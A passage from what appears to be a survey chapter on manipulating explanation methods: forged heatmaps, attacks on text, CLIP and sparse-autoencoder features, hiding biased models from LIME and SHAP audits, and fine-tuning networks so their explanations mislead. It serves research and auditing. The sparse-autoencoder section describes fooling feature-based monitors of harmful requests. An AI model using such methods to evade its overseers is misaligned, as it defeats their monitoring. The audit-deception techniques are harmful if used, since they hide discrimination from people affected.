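The sum of weights tends to grow with the number of inputs d, so thousands of invisible changes add up. But this model doesn't fully account for the attack, because every score changes by the same factor and a heatmap scaled to add up to 1 stays the same. Rearranging the heatmap requires a network with more than one such unit. The researchers show that in deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most disturbs the prediction, which lets an attacker change one without changing the other.

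Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker control of the entire heatmap. Their attacker picks a target heatmap t and minimises

‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where γ sets how much weight to give to preserving the output. The second term holds all the class probabilities in place, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues required only the same top class. The researchers took most of their targets from other photographs, so that a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. One target was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

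They tested six explanation methods on a network called VGG-16, using 100 images for each method. The methods were gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which computes a gradient after multiplying the network's weights by learned patterns. The forged heatmaps closely resembled their targets for all six. The network still assigned every image to the same class, and its outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. Results were comparable on three other network architectures.

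Their geometric account starts from all the inputs that receive the same score. These form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker who slides along the surface keeps the score exactly constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. In the example above, the surface is the wavy line x = c − 0.01 sin(100y). For a network with smooth units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient n, scaled to length 1, satisfies

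‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ βC × d(p, q)

λ is the strongest curvature of the surface near p, d is the distance between p and q along the surface, β measures how sharply the units bend, and C depends on the weights. On the wavy line, λ is 100, and moving from y = 0 to 0.0157 covers a distance of about 0.019, so the change can be at most 1.9. The actual change is 0.77, a turn of 45 degrees.

The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much gradients can change. It guarantees that they are stable where curvature is low, but proving that they are unstable where curvature is high takes experiments. For ReLUs, β is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The theorem also covers only plain gradients, so the evidence for blaming curvature in the other five methods is experimental.

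Integrated Gradients would resist the attack in the two-feature example. With a baseline of zero, it gives y a score of 0.01 sin(100y), which never exceeds 0.01. This may help explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found the method harder to attack. An attacker has more options with a photograph, because they can shift credit among thousands of pixels while the total stays the same.

### A wrong label with a normal heatmap

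Ordinary adversarial images often have odd heatmaps, so researchers had suggested inspecting heatmaps to catch them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an explanation-preserving attack that gets past such an inspection. The attacker minimises

ℓ(f(x′), c) + λ‖g(f, x′) − t‖²

with every pixel value within ε of the original. The first term, ℓ, is small when the network assigns the image to the wrong class c, and t is now the heatmap of the untouched image. Here λ is simply a weight. The search works better if the attacker first runs an ordinary attack for about 400 steps and only then starts repairing the heatmap.

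The researchers tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two classifiers and four explanation methods. The methods were plain gradients, class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM), and MASK and RTS, which both look for the part of the picture that the prediction depends on. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the explanation method. Between 96% and 100% of the attacks produced the chosen wrong class, about as many as with an ordinary attack.

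To compare two heatmaps, the researchers divided the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in at least one. This ratio is 1 for identical regions, and object-detection research commonly counts anything above 0.5 as a match. The attack's average ratio exceeded 0.5 for every method. With MASK, the ratio between the heatmaps of the misclassified images and those of the originals was 0.65, compared with 0.21 after an ordinary attack. With RTS, the figures were 0.93 and 0.29. The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, where the ratio was above 0.62 for all four methods.

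A normal heatmap on a misclassified image can still be faithful. It marks where the evidence was, so if the attacker's noise inside the lesion caused the error, a heatmap over the lesion shows the right location. But a doctor would be wrong to take it as a sign that the diagnosis is sound.

That defence fails for another experiment, a dual attack in which Zhang and colleagues targeted both a wrong class and a meaningless heatmap, a rectangle or circle placed at random. At least 99% of these attacks also changed the class. With CAM, the resulting heatmap differed by an average of 0.04 per pixel from the random target and 0.50 from the original heatmap, so the attacker had almost complete control. With plain gradients, the differences were 0.10 and 0.16, so the forgery was much less convincing.

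Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between predictions and explanations. Each method captures one aspect of what the network does, such as its gradients or the activations in a late layer, and the attacker has to control only that aspect. Their evidence is that a forgery made for one method seldom works on another. Images built to look normal under RTS were off by only 0.01 under that method but by 0.17 under CAM, not much better than the 0.22 of an ordinary attack. An inspector who computes a second kind of heatmap might therefore notice something wrong, unless the attacker has prepared for both.

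### Attacks that only need answers

The attackers so far had the network's weights, which an outsider submitting images to a hospital's system would not have. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker sees only the class probabilities and the heatmap returned for each query. Their algorithm, AttaXAI, minimises nearly the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues' attack. It submits many randomly perturbed copies of the image, finds which ones lower the loss, and shifts the image in the average direction of those perturbations, so it doesn't need to calculate the loss's gradient.

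The researchers allowed 50,000 queries per image and ran 100 random pairs of images for each combination of dataset, network and explanation method. No image changed class. On ImageNet with VGG-16, going from 10,000 queries to 50,000 cut the error in the forged heatmap by about a third but more than tripled the measured change to the image. In many runs the heatmap stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. The published averages begin at 10,000 queries, so they don't show how much of the original distance the attack closed. The researchers also concede that forgeries with a smaller numerical distance did not always look more convincing.

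Plain gradients were the easiest to manipulate. Guided Backpropagation resisted manipulation best on three of the four combinations of network and dataset, but it also gave nearly the same heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. A heatmap that mostly traces the edges in the photograph is hard to alter with changes too small to see, so resistance to attack is no evidence of faithfulness.

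An attack that needs tens of thousands of queries for one image would be easy to notice, but *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes one that needs only a single step. The attacker finds the class that the network ranks second for the image, say "cat" for a picture of a dog, and takes the photograph that the network most confidently classifies as a cat. The attacker then gets the explanation for the cat picture, selects the pixels with the highest positive scores, and blends them into the dog picture at a strength of 3% to 15%.

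On ImageNet, with one convolutional network and one transformer, blending the images changed saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP more than random noise of the same nominal strength did. The effect was larger on the transformer. Blending may have changed the explanations more partly because the blended images were slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy ones were. The attacker can't choose what the new heatmap will show, so the method is better suited to discrediting an explanation than to planting a particular one.

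### Words, captions and photographs

Text is harder to alter invisibly, because the smallest change is a different word or character. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced words with near-synonyms, starting with the words that mattered most to the prediction. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech, and the new sentence had to stay close in meaning and keep its predicted label. Among the sentences that qualified, they kept the one whose word scores differed most from the original's. For example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a sometimes exasperating film", and the classifier still rated it negative.

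The researchers attacked Integrated Gradients and LIME on three language models and three datasets. When the attack replaced fewer than a tenth of the words in film reviews, Integrated Gradients' ranking of words for DistilBERT had an average correlation of 0.65 with the original ranking. Choosing at random among the permitted replacements gave 0.80, so random replacements alone accounted for most of the fall from a perfect 1. The overlap between the more important half of the words before and after replacement was similar in both cases, at 0.77 for the attack and 0.81 for random choice. LIME gave similar correlations, 0.64 and 0.79, but its explanations rely on random sampling and vary somewhat even when the sentence stays the same.

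These numbers are stronger evidence that word scores are fragile than that attackers are powerful. The altered reviews read less naturally, and their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, more than doubled. Some change in the explanation is also reasonable when the words in the sentence change.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP turns the whole image and each candidate caption into vectors, then picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. A heatmap can explain the choice by highlighting the small patches of the image whose vectors match the caption's. Their attack, X-Shift, pushes some patch vectors towards a different word while keeping the whole-image vector near the correct word. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but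 the heatmap moved to the background.

| Dataset | Overlap of the most highlighted patches before and after the attack | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 0.004 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 0.000 |

The ranges cover three versions of CLIP, and an overlap of 1 would mean the heatmap had not moved. The attack clearly works on ImageNet but is weak on Flickr30k, where most of the highlighted area did not change. Perturbations made for one version also had some effect on others. The algorithm follows gradients through the network, although Babadi and Karimipour call the attack "grey-box" and write that it needs no access to the model's parameters. Those gradients are easy to get for CLIP, whose weights are public, and much harder to get for a private model.

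The design also suggests that the attack succeeds because CLIP's prediction comes from the whole-image vector and the heatmap from the patch vectors. The same network produces both, but nothing forces them to agree, so the attacker can change one without changing the other.

### Features inside a language model

Some explanations describe a model's internal state instead of its input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers label these features, for example with a topic or a tone, and hope to monitor models by watching which ones are active. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether changing one token, a word or piece of a word, can change which features are active.

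They used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3, with 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset. For each text, they attacked every position in turn and also tried adding one token at the end, then averaged the results. The search used gradients to find promising tokens and kept whichever changed the active features most.

When the attacker changed one token in a harmful request to the larger Gemma model, only 20% to 30% of the original top features remained. When the attacker tried to match the features of an unrelated harmless text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. The attacker could also switch over 60% of the individual features that were active for one text and inactive for the other, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off. The attack failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation, probably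 because many of them never activate on any text.

Li and colleagues also tested non-adversarial rewording by having another language model replace one word with a synonym. This removed 27% to 34% of the top features, depending on the model and autoencoder. But it never switched any of the individual features they had selected, so for someone who monitors a few particular features, ordinary rewording is less of a concern than an attack.

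To find out whether the language model or the autoencoder was fragile, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the language model's own activations. For each dataset, a probe detected one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in most cases the increase was below 2 points. The information was still in the language model, although the list of active features had changed.

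This is good evidence against using the autoencoder to monitor for harmful requests, but changes in the language model's activations may still explain part of the result. A probe for harmfulness can't detect other kinds of change in the activations, and a new word should cause some. The researchers assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, which is often false for single words. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, can reverse its meaning.

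### Is the method at fault, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the explanation methods. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is at one point, and it is correct both before and after the attack. In the sine wave example, the gradient for y is 1 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 0.0157. The two heatmaps differ because the network itself behaves differently at the two points.

This is right about plain gradients, but it doesn't make them more useful. Someone who asks whether y matters usually wants to know about changes larger than a thousandth, and no change in y can move the output by more than 0.02. Sarpong and Commey list adversarial manipulation among the failures that often come from a method's unstated assumptions. Here the assumption is that a very small neighbourhood is the relevant one. Averaging the gradient over a wider neighbourhood would give y a score near zero at both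 points. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original heatmaps by smoothing only the explanation, without changing the model's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with blaming only the model.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether fragile models cause fragile explanations. If they do, a model trained to withstand word replacements should have more stable explanations. The experiment did not show this. Their adversarially trained version of the BERT language model scored 0.53 on the film reviews, while DistilBERT scored 0.65. But the published comparison does not include an ordinary BERT, and the training protected the model's labels, not its gradients, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

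The reason that changing the input can change the explanation differs between methods. For plain gradients, the model's curvature is part of the cause. CLIP's patch maps are vulnerable because they use vectors that don't directly determine the prediction. For sparse autoencoders, probe results suggest that most of the weakness comes from the autoencoder.

Even a correct gradient can describe behaviour that never affects real cases. Suppose the bank's files also listed the tax each applicant paid, always exactly 20% of income. The bank could add a term c × (tax − 0.2 × income) to its model. This term is zero for every real applicant, so their scores would stay the same whatever the value of c, and training on them would give no reason to prefer one value to another. Yet the gradient for tax would be c, which could be large, zero or negative. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*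 (2020) gives the general version of this result. If a function is fixed only on the surface where the real data lie, its derivatives perpendicular to that surface can take any values.

Adversarial noise probably exploits the same freedom, since it moves a photograph in directions that real photographs don't vary in. The model's behaviour in those directions is arbitrary, and the gradient accurately reflects it. Leaving them out of the explanation seems easier than training a network to behave sensibly on inputs that nobody will submit, but doing so requires knowing which inputs are realistic.

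## Hiding a biased model from LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots

Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem when the attacker is the firm that owns the model. Many of the altered files that LIME and SHAP run through the model describe people who could not exist, so the firm can build a model that applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the altered files. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this deception to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars run cleaner during emissions tests.

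### One applicant, two rules

The model combines a biased rule b, a harmless rule ψ and a detector that separates real files from artificial ones:

e(x) = b(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Suppose the bank's files list each applicant's group (0 or 1), income, debt and tax, which is again always 20% of income. Rule b refuses everyone in group 1. Rule ψ refuses anyone with a debt above 12. The detector checks whether tax is 20% of income. An applicant from group 1 with an income of 40, tax of 8 and debt of 15 passes this check, so the bank applies rule b and refuses them because of their group.

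LIME adds random noise to the features, which breaks the link between income and tax:

| File | Group | Income | Tax | Tax rate | Debt | Rule applied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 15 | Biased | Refuse |
| Copy 1 | 1 | 43 | 7 | 16% | 11 | Harmless | Approve |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 38 | 9 | 24% | 16 | Harmless | Refuse |
| Copy 3 | 0 | 41 | 10 | 24% | 9 | Harmless | Approve |
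| Copy 4 | 1 | 36 | 8 | 22% | 14 | Harmless | Refuse |

Among the copies, each group has one approval and one refusal, and the two approved copies have the lowest debts. A linear surrogate fitted to group and debt gives group a weight of exactly zero, so the explanation attributes the decisions to debt.

SHAP is harder to fool. It replaces some of the applicant's values with those of a background row instead of adding noise. Suppose the background row is an approved customer from group 0 with an income of 60, tax of 12 and debt of 10. A mixture fails the tax check only if income comes from one person and tax from the other. Over all 16 mixtures, group gets a SHAP score of −0.67 and debt gets −0.33, whereas the biased rule alone would give −1 and 0, so the attack hides a third of the bias. If k features were linked in this way instead of two, more of the mixtures would fail the check and the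 group's score would be −2/(k + 1), which is only −0.18 for ten features.

Real data rarely contain such a neat rule, so Slack and colleagues trained the detector. They labelled real rows as real and altered copies as artificial, then fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The attacker needs a sample of real data and some idea of how the explanation method alters rows, but doesn't need to know when the audit will happen.

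### What the attack hid, and what it cost

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities). The biased rule used only race on COMPAS, only gender on German Credit, and only the white share of the population on Communities and Crime. The harmless rule used one unrelated feature. For German Credit, this was the loan rate as a percentage of income, and for the other two datasets it was a synthetic feature.

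| Dataset | Sensitive feature lost first place in LIME | Sensitive feature lost first place in SHAP | SHAP attack's agreement with the biased rule on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the synthetic feature got a weight of 0.42. When the harmless rule used two synthetic features, the attack's success rates against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's completeness, which spreads credit over several features when no single one explains the prediction.

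The last column shows how often the firm's model still agreed with the biased rule on real cases. The models built to fool LIME always did, but those built to fool SHAP sometimes didn't, because their detectors mistook some real people for artificial copies. The harmless rule relies on a random yes-or-no feature, so it would agree with the biased rule about half the time. The 91% agreement on COMPAS therefore suggests that the harmless rule decided roughly 18% of real cases there, and the same calculation gives about half on Communities and Crime. When Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the COMPAS attack on SHAP, they measured this share directly and found it was 20%.

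The attack's success depends on the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of artificial files it catches with how often its alarms are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On COMPAS, LIME revealed the bias until the F1 score reached about 0.8 and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to deteriorate at around 0.45, but hiding the bias from it completely required a very accurate detector. Changing LIME's distance measure or neighbourhood width did not help the auditor. Summarising SHAP's background data with 5 or 15 cluster centres, instead of the 10 the attacker expected, did not help either. But a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a firm that doesn't know which method the auditor will use has a harder task.

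These rules are so crude that an auditor could catch them without an explanation method. On COMPAS, counting decisions by race would be enough, because the biased rule labels every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else. In the loan example, the auditor could change only the applicant's group, from 1 to 0. The file would still pass the tax check, and the refusal would become an approval. The attack therefore mainly threatens audits that treat a low LIME or SHAP score for race as proof that a model ignores it.

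### Making the artificial files harder to spot

A detector fails if artificial files look like real ones. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows that are close to the applicant. Each row's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant in the features being replaced. Mixing the applicant, who earns 40, with someone who earns 41 and pays 8.2 in tax can produce a file with an income of 40 and a tax of 8.2, a rate of 20.5%. Mixing the applicant with the customer who earns 60 can produce a rate of 30%, which is much easier to detect.

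Two kinds of detector were much worse at telling mixtures from real data when σ was small. For ten people from COMPAS, the harmless feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the credit than under standard SHAP. Ten people is a small sample, and Neighbourhood SHAP also measures something different from standard SHAP, because it compares an applicant with similar people instead of everyone. In a bicycle-rental dataset, the temperature on a very hot day raised the predicted number of rentals compared with an average day but lowered it compared with other hot days. As σ shrinks further, every feature's score goes to zero, including the sensitive feature's. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that scores become noisy where data are sparse and that ordinary distances can mislead when there are many features.

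Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja instead replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with programs that learn the data's distribution and generate new rows. The best of these programs used an ensemble of decision trees. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also let the attacker train the detector on the output of the same generator, as a competent attacker would. The table shows how often the sensitive feature came first in the explanation, so higher numbers are better for the auditor.

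| Explanation method | Detector trained on | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIME | Original samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME with tree generator | Original samples | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LIME with tree generator | Tree generator | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Original SHAP | Original samples | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP with tree generator | Original samples | 93% | 28% | 24% |
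| SHAP with tree generator | Tree generator | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The results are less encouraging than the paper's title suggests. LIME improved greatly on two datasets but not at all on the third, where many features are shares that must add up to a whole. The researchers suspect that the generator failed to reproduce this constraint and the detector learned it. SHAP's gain on COMPAS disappeared once the attacker had the generator. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling existing feature values, did better without any changes. It ranked the sensitive feature first in 77% of COMPAS cases and 67% of German Credit cases, but in only 8% of Communities and Crime cases.

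An attacker can also apply the biased rule only when the detector is fairly sure that a file is real. Against LIME with the tree generator, an attacker who required a 30% probability that a file was real applied the bias to 85% of COMPAS defendants, and LIME ranked race first every time. At 50%, the bias affected 54% of defendants, and race came first for 75%. At 60%, race never came first, so the attacker could still get past the better sampling, but only by applying the bias to just 28% of defendants and treating the rest fairly.

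Knockoffs are synthetic features built so that swapping any of them with the originals leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A mixture of an applicant's real features and their knockoffs should then look like a real file, whichever features SHAP replaces. In a test on German Credit with ten knockoffs per applicant, SHAP revealed the importance of gender for most applicants, and the attacker's random forest could no longer tell the artificial files from real ones. However, each knockoff depends on all the applicant's features, including those SHAP is supposed to treat as unknown, so the replacement values vary too little and the scores tend to shrink. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds that knockoffs match the real distribution only under certain conditions, which most realistic cases do not meet.

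### Catching the switch between rules

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, leave the sampling alone and look for answers that don't fit the real data nearby. They compare the model's decision on a file with its decisions on the most similar real files, using the score

d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours that received the same decision and d_other the distance to those that received a different one. If refused neighbours are at a distance of 1 and approved ones at 4, a refusal scores 0.8 and an approval 0.2. A model that changes rules on artificial files should score lower on them than on real ones.

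The size of this gap separated attacked from honest models in every experiment. The margin was wide for SHAP, with gaps of at most 0 for honest models and at least 0.12 for attacked ones. For LIME, the largest honest gap was 0.11 and the smallest attacked gap was 0.12, so an auditor setting the threshold in advance could easily have got it wrong. The models were also simple rules, and an honest but complicated model may behave strangely on unrealistic files too, which could cause false alarms.

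Carmichael and Scheirer also use the score to repair explanations by discarding artificial files with suspicious answers and drawing new ones. On COMPAS, this returned race to the top features. The auditor needs their own representative data, preferably rows the firm did not use for training. However, a tenth of the COMPAS data worked nearly as well as all of it.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to mediocre detectors with SHAP's slower decline against good ones. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually. But they used detectors designed for LIME or SHAP alone, and they concede that a fair test needs one designed for the combination. Multiplication is also a doubtful way to combine the scores.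 In the loan example, LIME gives the group feature a score of 0 and SHAP gives it −0.67, so the product is 0 and the bias that SHAP partly revealed disappears. Two negative scores would also give a positive product.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* has the auditor explain unrealistic files too, which is the opposite of realistic sampling. The auditor draws each feature independently from the data, computes SHAP scores for the resulting files and averages the size of each feature's scores. The paper proves that, with this sampling, a feature can safely be discarded if its average is small, and extends the result to KernelSHAP. Where real files are a tiny part of all possible combinations, though, the average would presumably have to be very small before the auditor could conclude much about real people.

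Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods are structurally unable to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The experiments support this only in part, by showing that a low score for race doesn't prove a model is unbiased. A high score is much better evidence that a model is biased, because a firm has no reason to make a harmless model look biased.

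### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

A firm can also leave the model alone and manipulate the reference data. Suppose a linear risk model adds 2 points for people with a sensitive feature s = 1. If nobody in the background data has the feature, its mean there is 0, and the formula w(x − mean) gives an applicant who has it an attribution of

2 × (1 − 0) = 2

If 80% of the background rows have it, the attribution falls to

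2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4

The model and the applicant's prediction are the same in both cases. But if the other features don't change, the average background prediction rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points, and an auditor who knows the average for all customers would notice. To avoid this, the firm needs background rows that lower the attribution without visibly changing the distribution of predictions.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) automates the search for such rows. In the paper's scenario, an auditor has the model's outputs for every person in two groups and sees that one group gets better results. The firm replies that legitimate features explain the difference. To check, the auditor computes SHAP scores that divide the gap between the groups among the features, using one group as the people to explain and the other as the background. For privacy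 reasons, the firm supplies only a sample of complete rows from each group, and it chooses the background rows dishonestly.

This arrangement prevents the trick with the background mean because everybody in the background group has the same value of s. If s adds a fixed amount to every score, each background row gives it the same attribution, and no selection of rows can hide it. The attack works only when the effect of s varies with other features. For example, if s has an attribution of −0.3 compared with tenants and −0.1 compared with homeowners, and the group has equal numbers of each, the full group's average is −0.2, but a sample with 10% tenants gives −0.12.

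The attacker chooses a weight ωⱼ for each background row to minimise

β Σⱼ ωⱼφₛ(zⱼ) + λW

where φₛ(zⱼ) is the sensitive feature's attribution when row zⱼ is the background, and β is the sign of the honest total, so that minimising the sum pushes the attribution towards zero. W is the Wasserstein distance between the honest and manipulated distributions of model outputs, the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. If tenants and homeowners both score 0.7, changing their shares costs nothing. If tenants score 0.7 and homeowners 0.9, moving 40% of the weight from one to the other gives W = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A larger λ makes the attack stealthier and weaker.

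The firm tries many values of λ, draws samples using the resulting weights, and runs the two tests it expects the auditor to use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of outputs, and the Wald test compares their averages. The firm then keeps the value of λ that most reduces the sensitive feature's attribution while rarely failing either test. On real datasets, the attack cut this attribution by up to 90%. On Adult Income, a census dataset, gender went from the most negative attribution to sixth place. The auditor can reproduce these figures with the standard SHAP software, because the rows and predictions are genuine.

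Laberge and colleagues note that the software draws 100 rows at random from larger background datasets, so small samples are normal. Small samples make the attack easier to hide because statistical tests are less likely to detect it. A larger sample would leave the firm fewer options, and it would have none if an auditor picked the row numbers. The tests check only the model's outputs, so an auditor who also knew how many tenants the group contained could catch the manipulation in the example above.

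Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. Suppose a model subtracts 0.3 from the score of anyone over 60 who has no savings. If half the rows describe people without savings, the plot drops by 0.15 at age 60. If only a tenth do, it drops by 0.03, and age appears almost irrelevant. An attacker can also alter the values in the rows instead of selecting rows. Baniecki and colleagues introduced this kind of data poisoning for partial dependence plots in 2021 and for SHAP a year later. It also needs features that interact. In the bank's original model they don't, so changing the debts in the data moves the income plot up or down but cannot change its slope.

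Concept-based explanations also depend on reference data. To measure how much "zebra" depends on stripes, an analyst collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two using the network's internal activations. The direction from random to striped is the concept vector. The explanation reports the share of zebra pictures whose "zebra" score rises when their activations move in that direction. Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge showed in 2021 that an attacker can manipulate this result by slightly changing the example pictures, without altering the network or the zebra pictures. In two dimensions, suppose the "zebra" score rises along (1, 0) for every zebra picture. With a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6), the effect of stripes is 0.8. If altered examples turn the vector to about (−0.1, 1), the effect becomes −0.1, and the reported share falls from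 100% to zero. Analysts can avoid this attack by collecting the examples themselves, since downloading them means trusting whoever published them.

### Giving people each other's scores

In output shuffling, the attacker keeps the same set of scores, and therefore the same average, but changes which person gets which score. Suppose two men score 0.9 and 0.8, two women score 0.4 and 0.3, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. If the second man and the first woman exchange scores, the bank approves one man and one woman instead of two men.

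*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) proves that exact Shapley values cannot detect such attacks, because they are averages, which do not depend on the order of the scores. SHAP software only estimates Shapley values, and its estimates sometimes exposed the shuffling. Two versions of the software differed in which kinds of shuffling they detected. The paper suggests checking the model's outputs for consistency as an additional safeguard.

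Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, tried to make shuffling less conspicuous with what they call identity re-association attacks. One version sorts people by score and goes down the list several times. Wherever a member of one group is directly above a member of the other, it swaps the two with a set probability. The other version swaps people up to a few places apart. The attacker needs to know everyone's score and group, but nothing else about the model.

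On a diabetes dataset of 520 patients from Bangladesh, a logistic regression's rate of positive predictions was 0.47 higher for one gender than for the other. Ten passes with an exchange probability of 0.25 reduced this difference to −0.01, and SHAP's score for gender was effectively zero. But the attack made other fairness measures worse. Among patients with diabetes, the gap between the genders' rates of positive predictions went from 0.09 to −0.13. On German Credit, the same settings doubled the difference in positive predictions, from −0.06 to −0.12. The results are mixed because the algorithm only ever moves one group down the list. This reduces a gap when that group starts with higher scores and widens it otherwise, so the attacker has to know which group scores higher and when to stop.

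Khan and Khan imagine the attacker as a model distributor or someone who controls the logs. If the bank acts on the true scores and gives the auditor shuffled ones, the auditor can compare a sample of logged scores with the decisions people received, or rerun the model on their files. If the bank acts on the shuffled scores, its decisions do become more balanced between the groups, but some people get another person's result.

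### The same information in different columns

Ordinary data preparation can also hide a feature's importance. Suppose a risk model adds 2 points for members of group A, one of three equally common ethnic groups. If the data have a column for membership of A, a member gets a SHAP score of

2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1.33

The firm could instead use a column for B and a column for C, and identify members of A by zeros in both. The model becomes 2 − 2B − 2C, which gives every real person the same score as before. A member of A now gets −2 × (0 − 1/3) = 0.67 from each column. If debt has an attribution of 1, it moves from second most important feature to first.

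Grouping values into bands has a similar effect. If a model subtracts 0.01 for each year of age and the average age is 40, a 59-year-old gets an attribution of −0.19. If the firm records everyone aged 40 to 59 as 50 and the average stays about the same, the attribution shrinks to −0.10. The person's score also rises by 0.09, but the decision changes only if they were close to the threshold. Hwang and colleagues reported in 2025 that common choices, such as how to band age and encode race, can change SHAP's results enough to obscure discrimination.

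An auditor can undo the split in the first example by adding the scores of all columns that encode ethnic group, which gives 1.33 again. When features interact, this sum can differ from the score ethnic group would get as a single feature, so the auditor should have SHAP add or remove these columns together. To undo the banding, the auditor needs the original ages.

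## Altering the model so that its explanations deceive

The model that fooled LIME and SHAP joined two rules with a detector, an arrangement that anyone who read its code would notice. A firm can also build the deception into the weights of an ordinary neural network. It takes a trained network and fine-tunes it, meaning that it continues the training for a while, with a loss that has two parts:

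total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss keeps the network accurate. The explanation loss is small when the explanations look the way the firm wants, and λ sets how much that loss counts. Gradients, Grad-CAM and similar methods calculate explanations using the network's weights, so training can change the explanations just as it changes the predictions.

### Steering the heatmaps

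In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three well-known ImageNet classifiers with four explanation losses. One pushed the heatmap to the edges of the picture, wherever the object was. Another lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third moved the heatmap's centre of mass. The fourth swapped the heatmaps of two classes, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the explanation for "African elephant" would highlight the fire engine.

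They then tested the attacks on 10,000 validation images not used in the fine-tuning. The first three attacks fooled Grad-CAM on 67% to almost 100% of the images, depending on the network and the attack, and layer-wise relevance propagation on 27% to almost 100%. Swapping was less reliable, working on about 95% of 200 test pictures for one combination of network and method but on hardly any for DenseNet121, the newest of the three networks. The networks' accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Heo and colleagues set their own thresholds for what counted as fooled, which Noppel considers subjective, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that one change to the weights altered the heatmaps of thousands of unseen images.

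The new heatmaps would be faithful if fine-tuning had changed which pixels the networks relied on. To test this for DenseNet121, Heo and colleagues damaged the pixels of each image in the order of importance given by a heatmap and recorded how fast the prediction got worse. The original network's heatmaps identified the pixels that mattered to the manipulated network almost exactly as well as those that mattered to the original. The manipulated network's own heatmaps identified its important pixels less well than a random order did. For this network and attack, the reasons for the predictions had stayed much the same and the new explanations were false.

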